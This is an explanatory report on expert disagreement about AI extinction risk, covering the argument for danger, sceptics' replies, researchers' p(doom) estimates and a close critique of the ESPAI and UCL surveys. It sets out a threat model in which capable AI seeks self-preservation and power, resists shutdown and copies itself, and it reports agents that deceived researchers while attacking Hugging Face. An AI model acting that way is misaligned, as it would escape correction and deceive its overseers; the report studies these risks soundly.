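# Disagreement over whether AI could cause human extinction, and its psychological effect on researchers who take the risk seriously

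## The question in dispute and how opinion on it is measured

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers who build and study AI give estimates of this risk that range from near zero to above 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious, while LeCun thinks it is close to zero.

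In this report, worried researchers are those who find the arguments for existential risk sound and think the risk is serious now. Sceptics think the risk is negligible or too distant to matter yet, or that the question is badly posed. AI safety is research that aims to reduce the risks of AI systems. It also covers many everyday harms, but the part relevant here deals with catastrophe.

### Possible, likely, urgent

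People often treat three separate claims about an AI catastrophe as one. The first is that it is possible, meaning that nothing we know rules it out. The second, which is much stronger, is that it is likely. The third is that the risk deserves priority now over other things researchers and governments could work on.

A person can agree that reducing the risk should be a priority without thinking catastrophe likely. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, his 2023 replies to sceptics, Bengio argues that even a small probability deserves serious attention when the possible harm is so large. Someone might also think catastrophe quite likely in the long run but give it no priority today, because it is too far off or because nothing anyone does now would help.

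In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety called for the world to treat reducing AI's extinction risk as "a global priority", along with preventing pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. According to its preamble, the statement was kept short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

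That sentence makes a claim about priority and gives no probability, and people with very different estimates signed it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some of them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many prominent researchers wanted the risk taken seriously, but they give little evidence of how large those researchers thought it was.

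### The argument for danger

Versions differ, but the core of the worried researchers' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research, and they may well succeed.
2. To make these systems useful, developers give them goals and let them act on their own.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to make a system's goals match what people actually want, so some systems will pursue something else.
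4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has resources and cannot be overruled. A capable system will therefore tend to protect itself and gather power, whatever its goal is.
5. People who try to correct such a system or switch it off are then in its way. If it is far more capable than they are, they will probably lose.
6. Control lost in this way may never come back, and humanity could die out, either because the system removes people as an obstacle or as a side effect of what it does.

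AI safety researchers call the tendency to seek self-preservation and power "instrumental convergence", because both are useful for achieving very different goals. The argument does not depend on AI being malicious or conscious.

In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton imagines an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really intelligent one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and did not want to be killed. Hinton argues that greater intelligence makes the system safer only if its main concern is human well-being, and that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have. Bengio likewise says that a system may understand what people want and still not do it, just as corporations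 understand the law and keep finding loopholes. Much of the dispute is about whether a very capable system would do what people want, since both sides can agree that it would understand its instructions.

Bengio also loosens the capability requirement, saying that an AI would not have to beat people at everything. One that was good only with language could manipulate or pay people to act for it in the physical world. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes loss of control as one of two broad routes to catastrophe that worry experts. In the other, people deliberately use powerful AI as a weapon or to make one, and the system does what they ask.

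### Three common replies

Sceptics usually object to the argument at one of three points. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning on how far they agreed with the three objections.

The most popular objection, with 42% agreeing, was that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) for the survey as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. LeCun gives a technical reason for thinking it is far away. According to Brown University (2026), he regards large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI will need "world models", which predict the state of the world after an action and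 learn from images, video and other noisy data as well as text. If he is right, rapid progress in language models is only weak evidence of how near the dangerous systems are.

Bengio grants that fundamental pieces were missing when he wrote, and that solving one research problem tends to reveal another. He is concerned even if present methods aren't enough, because many groups are working on the missing pieces with enormous budgets, any of them might succeed within years, and governments adapt slowly, so waiting for certainty would mean starting too late. This objection also becomes outdated faster than the others. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led Bengio to cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. Hinton has shortened his estimate as well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), relayed his remark that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10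 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. Some of Field's 42% may have changed their views too.

Another objection is that AI is a tool, and 37% of Field's respondents agreed that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own. Bengio answers that many AI systems already have goals in the only sense the argument needs. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching some result, and it takes little work to turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. Hinton points to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been assigned to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and Ma recounts that they worked together and deceived human researchers to hide what they were doing. The incident is fairly strong evidence that agents can adopt subgoals nobody gave them, but weaker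 evidence of anything like a drive, because the subgoals still served a task that people had set.

In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. They have a point about present systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, judges that today's AI is not capable of causing humanity to lose control. It would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Worried researchers answer that a system with all those abilities could foresee the shutdown and prevent it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. Being able to turn off today's AI therefore doesn't tell us much about whether people could turn off the more capable systems in dispute.

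### How small disagreements become large ones

Someone who is only half persuaded by each objection needs a way to combine them. Bengio proposed a poll that asks for four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
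- C: given A, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. An invented sceptic who answers 10%, 30%, 10% and 90% gets 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.4%. An invented worried colleague who answers 90%, 80%, 50% and 30% gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57%. Neither claimed to be certain of anything, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 150. Bengio's "catastrophe" is broader than extinction because it includes severe damage to human rights and democracy, but the arithmetic works the same way for narrower definitions.

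### The numbers that researchers give

Most people skip the intermediate steps and give one figure, their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability they assign to AI leading to an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Time limits also vary, and many people give none.

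Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimate, which Field reports as 99% and Axios as 99.99%. LeCun declines to give a figure and calls any number a wild guess, though he says that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is among those in between. The BBC reported his estimate, as did Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) afterward.

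| Researcher | Date | Estimate | Outcome and time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | reported 2026 | 99.99% | p(doom), no time limit given | Axios |
| Hendrycks | 2023 | above 80% | p(doom), no time limit given | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Bengio | 2023 | about 20% | "catastrophic" outcome, no time limit given | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Slashdot |
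| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 凤凰网 |
| LeCun | reported 2026 | no figure | far less likely than nuclear holocaust | Axios |

People quote several different figures from Hinton, so they need careful reading. In 2024 he put his personal estimate above 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, and explained that the 10 to 20% he usually gives takes into account the views of people he knows who think the risk is lower. By July 2025 he was giving 20% within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In September 2026, responding to Hubinger's claim about the next ten years, he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to calculate it. If his 10% covers the same ten years, he had not become more optimistic since July 2025, because 10% over ten years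 and 20% over twenty both come to roughly 1% a year.

The number reported as someone's p(doom) can depend heavily on how doom is defined. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way within the same ten years.

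*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* points out a further ambiguity. A high figure may come from somebody who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe or from somebody who thinks it can but won't, and those two people would give very different advice.

### Reading an opinion survey

A collection of famous people's views can show how widely opinion ranges, but not how many researchers hold each view, because journalists look for striking opinions and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues a case. Estimating those numbers requires asking a large group the same question, and the result depends heavily on who is in the group.

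Field sent most of the invitations to authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 personal contacts and a group of AI safety fellows at Cambridge. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. AI safety researchers made up 9%, about ten people at most, so one or two unusual answers could shift their average noticeably. Publishing a conference paper shows skill in machine learning, but the probability of catastrophe depends just as much on how companies, armies and governments behave.

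The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Field invited 1,090 people and 111 answered, a rate of 10%. A low rate distorts the result if those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, an error called non-response bias. Worried researchers may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about AI safety, or sceptics may be keener to register their annoyance, and one can't tell which from the answers alone. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8%, if all 979 people who didn't answer disagreed, to about 98%, if they all agreed. Nobody thinks either extreme is realistic, but a larger sample with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. It helps more to keep the topic out of the invitation, or to compare the people who answered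 with those who didn't on things such as seniority and country.

Answers can also change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. Christiano's two numbers are for different events, so they are not an example. To detect a framing effect, a researcher could ask a random half of the sample for the chance that humanity survives AI and the other half for the chance that it does not. If the two averages add up to much more or less than 100%, the wording affected the answers.

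A question can also combine several claims. Agreeing that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" means accepting both a forecast and a view about priorities. In Field's results, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, while 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These answers can be consistent, because a person can think that others exaggerate a risk and that it still deserves attention. But a newspaper could report the same people as sceptics or as worried, depending on which question it picked.

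Finally, the choice of summary statistic affects the result. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of existential catastrophe: 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74%. The median, or middle value of the ranked answers, is 5%, while the mean, or average, is 16.2%.

The median doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. It would still be 5% if the three highest answers had all been 10%, although nobody in the group would then expect disaster with any confidence. The mean, 16.2%, depends heavily on a few high answers. The two highest, 40% and 74%, make up 70% of the total, and without the highest the mean drops to 9.8%. Nobody gave an answer very close to 16.2%, and seven of the ten were below it. The mean is therefore a bad description of the typical researcher's view, though it is a sensible figure for someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants a single risk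 to plan around.

News reports often use a third summary, the share of people whose estimates are at or above some threshold. Here, four of the ten people gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That sounds much more alarming than a median of 5%, although both figures come from the same ten answers.

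## Surveys asking machine-learning researchers for probabilities of extinction

In the early 2010s, some people worried about superintelligent AI and others dismissed it as science fiction, but nobody had good numbers on how many experts held each view. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, what risks this would bring and how quickly. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years later. Such results depend on which groups the surveyors choose. The organisers of a later project instead wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published at the field's leading venues.

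### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

That later project, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), is the source of the often repeated figure of a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading each round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) includes more about the 2022 round.

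For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Between 11 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%.

The team tried to attract people with no particular interest in AI risk. They first offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The team announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it included some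 of the researchers' names and affiliations, and links to earlier rounds.

Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, which let the team cover many topics and test several wordings of the same question. Nearly everyone answered two questions on catastrophe. For one, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

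The other question was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions. In the first, the cause was "future AI advances". In the second, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, but with a time limit of 100 years.

### What the respondents answered in 2023

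| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

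Respondents' answers varied widely. On the plain extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more. These high answers raise the mean to three times the median. On the general question about outcomes, one respondent in ten put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more.

Some of the differences between the rows are illogical. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the question that specifies loss of control should get lower probabilities than the plain one, but it got higher ones. Given how much individual answers varied, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 round had the same pattern (20.5% against 15.7%). Naming a specific route to disaster probably makes the disaster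 easier to imagine, so people rate it as more likely. Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy.

The first row has a similar problem. Its mean should be higher than the 16.2% on the plain extinction question, because "extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction, permanent disempowerment and other disasters, and because the question assumes that HLMI arrives. Yet the mean was 9%. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, so they were considering the good outcomes when they estimated the probability of the bad ones.

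Adding a time limit of 100 years lowered the mean estimate by less than two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, or they may not adjust their answers much for dates.

The question's wording can double the mean, and it moves the median between 5% and 10%. This is a serious problem for anyone using one of these figures to estimate the risk. It matters less for describing the range of opinion, because a large minority of respondents gave at least 10% under every wording.

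### Most of those who see a real risk are optimists

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who put the risk at 5% or higher. In total, 58% of respondents put the risk that high, so optimists made up more than half of this group.

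Pessimists were just as mixed, and 59% of them gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The typical respondent was therefore unlike either person that public debate about AI usually features, one who expects doom and one who finds the idea absurd.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument behind the worry, which they summarised from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He warns that a very capable AI would carry out a request literally, even where the result is not what people had in mind. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

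Respondents also rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. According to Grace and colleagues, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below even odds. The argument for danger depends heavily on capable systems tending to gather power, so this may be where many of these researchers stop accepting it, though opinions on this trait varied a lot.

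A much larger share, 70%, wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. Respondents could hold this view without ever thinking about extinction, because Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. Their examples included research on making systems easier to interpret and on policies to spread the benefits of AI.

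### Changes between 2016 and 2023

The team kept the questions almost identical across rounds, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
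| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The median probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% throughout, but the share who gave 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers became less worried in the year ChatGPT came out. Mean answers to the two extinction questions that appeared in both years hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on the plain version and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the version about control. However, only about 150 people answered each question in 2022.

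The 2022 survey also had a higher dropout rate, with 27% of its 738 respondents leaving before the end, compared with 5% in 2023. If people with little interest in the subject were more likely to leave, the 2022 figures are too high and some of the decline reflects who finished the survey rather than a change in opinion. The move from two venues to six is a less likely cause, because 2023 respondents from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, held much the same opinions as the full sample.

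The shift towards earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much clearer than any change in the estimates of disaster. In fourteen months, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The estimates of disaster stayed level or fell over the same period, even though researchers expected powerful AI sooner.

### Two surveys with lower figures

Baobao Zhang and colleagues found less concern in a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability was 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcomes and 20% for extremely good ones. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI used the same venues and the same description of the outcome, but both produced a median of 5%. Because one round came before the 2019 survey and the other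 after, a steady trend in opinion can't explain the 2%. It more likely comes from differences in who responded or in the rest of the questionnaire. Either way, the lower figure is a good reason not to treat 5% as a fixed property of the field.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. They asked whether respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. About 5% of the target population took part (327 of 6,323 people), a third of ESPAI's response rate.

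That result seems low compared with ESPAI, where most respondents gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance, especially since nuclear war is less severe than extinction. But the question covered only disasters that result from an AI's decisions, which leaves out people using AI as a weapon. "Plausible" is also vague. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance might well not call it plausible, while someone who gives it 20% probably would. If respondents call a catastrophe plausible when they give it a chance of around 10% or more, the 36% fits quite well with the 38% to 51% of ESPAI respondents who gave 10% or more.

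### The charge of leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some also had respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every researcher believes. He argued that people could use almost any result from such questions to support alarming conclusions.

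Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her longer defence of the method, she adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

Dietterich is right that the general question assumes HLMI will exist. A researcher who thinks it never will could give extremely bad outcomes 20% and still believe the overall risk is zero. But the three versions of the extinction question didn't make this assumption and drew higher answers, so the assumption can't explain the high figures. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because every version mentioned extinction, and naming an outcome may make people give it more weight than they otherwise would.

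Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. Naming a mechanism wouldn't necessarily have lowered the figures, since the version of the question that named loss of control got the highest answers. He has a point about vagueness, though, and Grace partly agrees. She writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to severe disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments, and she thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the median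 respondent's answer.

### Who answered and who didn't

The survey's most obvious weakness is that 85% of the people contacted did not respond. Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for this kind of survey. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when invitations go to more than 20,000 people, and a larger 2025 University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons are a fair defence of the team's effort, but they are weak evidence about whether the sample is skewed.

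A small difference in willingness to respond would be enough to put the true median below 5%. Suppose that half of the researchers contacted would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. If 17% of that half responded and 13% of the other half did, the share among respondents would be roughly the 58% that the survey found.

The finding that a large minority is worried is much less vulnerable to response bias. Suppose only one researcher in ten would have put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. To produce the 38% in the results, about 57% of those researchers would have had to respond, against 10% of everyone else. A gap that wide is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk. A smaller skew might mean the true share was about 31%.

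There were also 492 people who opened the survey, looked at the first pages and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share of people putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 58% to 49%. Few people dropped out once they had started, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women responded at 66% of the base rate, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. More responses from women might lower the high answers a little, since women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of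 10% on extinction, so more responses from this group would raise the estimates. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5%.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take the survey. She suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people are less likely to answer such emails than junior people who are keen to be heard. The citation figures support her point about participation but give less reason to think it changed the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field made somewhat more difference, as 48% of those with at least twenty years' experience gave a probability that high.

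Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT and AIES. The survey covers authors at the large technical venues, but researchers who specialise in the social effects of AI may well judge the risk differently.

The comparisons of age, workplace and country cannot detect people who, like Dietterich, stayed away because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only twelve people used it, and two of them said that one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to estimate how common such people are, but they confirm that some people stayed away because of their opinions.

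*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far self-selection can go. It put an adapted version of ESPAI's plain extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, though differences in the answer format, an addition to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI may also have contributed to the gap. An invitation that announces a survey's subject could attract a similar group.

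### Ties to the AI safety community

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Critics told Scientific American that these ties may have influenced the framing of the questions. The ties might also attract respondents who share the movement's concerns, or put off people who dislike it.

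Grace has some evidence on the second possibility. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation known for its warnings about AI), and some with none. Response rates before the reminders were 8–9% whichever logos she used. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation as she went along. Different logos could also have attracted different people even though the response rates were similar.

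Grace argues that such funding is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that they spent much of it on paying respondents to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who worry about extinction may still be more inclined to think of questions about it. The public questionnaire is a better safeguard against this than anyone's motives, since critics can judge the wording for themselves.

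A more direct test is to leave out everyone with a strong interest in the topic. Respondents reported how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Among those who chose "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) or "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this"), the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

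The median stays at 5% without the AI safety enthusiasts, which is good evidence that they did not create it, but isn't evidence that the figure is well founded. When people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as the whole group, the answer may reflect a common habit of saying 5% for things that seem unlikely but can't be ruled out. The result also doesn't show that respondents who had barely thought about AI risk were like the researchers who had thought about it just as little and ignored the survey email.

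People who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. Thinking about the arguments may have raised their estimates, or they may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried. The survey reached each person only once per round, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether 5% means 5%

Few people have much practice with small probabilities, so someone who considers extinction next to impossible might still write 5% because it feels like a small number. The best evidence for this worry comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. When they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates were almost a million times lower.

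Grace thinks this is unlikely to have distorted her results much. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would most naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny probability. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the lightning effect only once.

Her reply counts against the idea that most respondents really meant one in a million. It counts less strongly against a milder version, in which people with no definite probability in mind pick 5% as a polite way of saying "probably not". A future round could test this by giving a random half of the AI researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

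Other answers in the survey give more reason for caution about exact figures. Respondents also estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This milestone is nearly the same as HLMI, but in 2023 the date for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The wording of the HLMI question also affected the answers. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the answers of those who were given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away.

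Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Dietterich told Scientific American that most of them probably weren't doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey contains no evidence that they were. Grace says the figures are still useful because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that assumption even if every estimate is a rough guess, but it is far weaker evidence of how large the risk is than of what researchers believed.

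### The age of the results

The 2023 respondents gave these answers in October of that year, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and before the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. As a group, they expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which it has already done. Many would presumably answer some of the questions differently now. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but when the paper on the 2023 round appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

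Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differ and the groups surveyed may differ too. Neither question measures how likely researchers think extinction is. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their forecasts for powerful AI forward by more than a decade without raising their estimates of disaster, so faster progress since then may not have raised them either.

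## Surveys asking researchers what worries them most

When the results of the 2023 ESPAI came out in January 2024, the news headlines were, as Scientific American noted, all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In late 2025, Karanam answered the question in her own headline, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "our survey suggests not". Her team at University College London (UCL) had asked thousands of AI researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, and only 3% had named existential risk.

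The two figures look contradictory, but they answer different questions, and the same person could have contributed to both.

### How the UCL team ran its survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They collected the names of 165,226 authors from papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal. The papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing). They then emailed a random 99,516 of these authors. This group is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it.

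The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, with two reminders and no payment. The team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had doctorates and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

Most of the questions offered fixed answers, but one let respondents write their own: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This question didn't prompt them to think of extinction, as Dietterich complained ESPAI did. The drawback was that the team had to interpret 3,718 written answers. They tried topic-sorting software, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then cut them to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

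### What researchers named

The table gives the four most common worries, followed by hype and the categories closest to existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
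| Hype | 5.1% | exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | the development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

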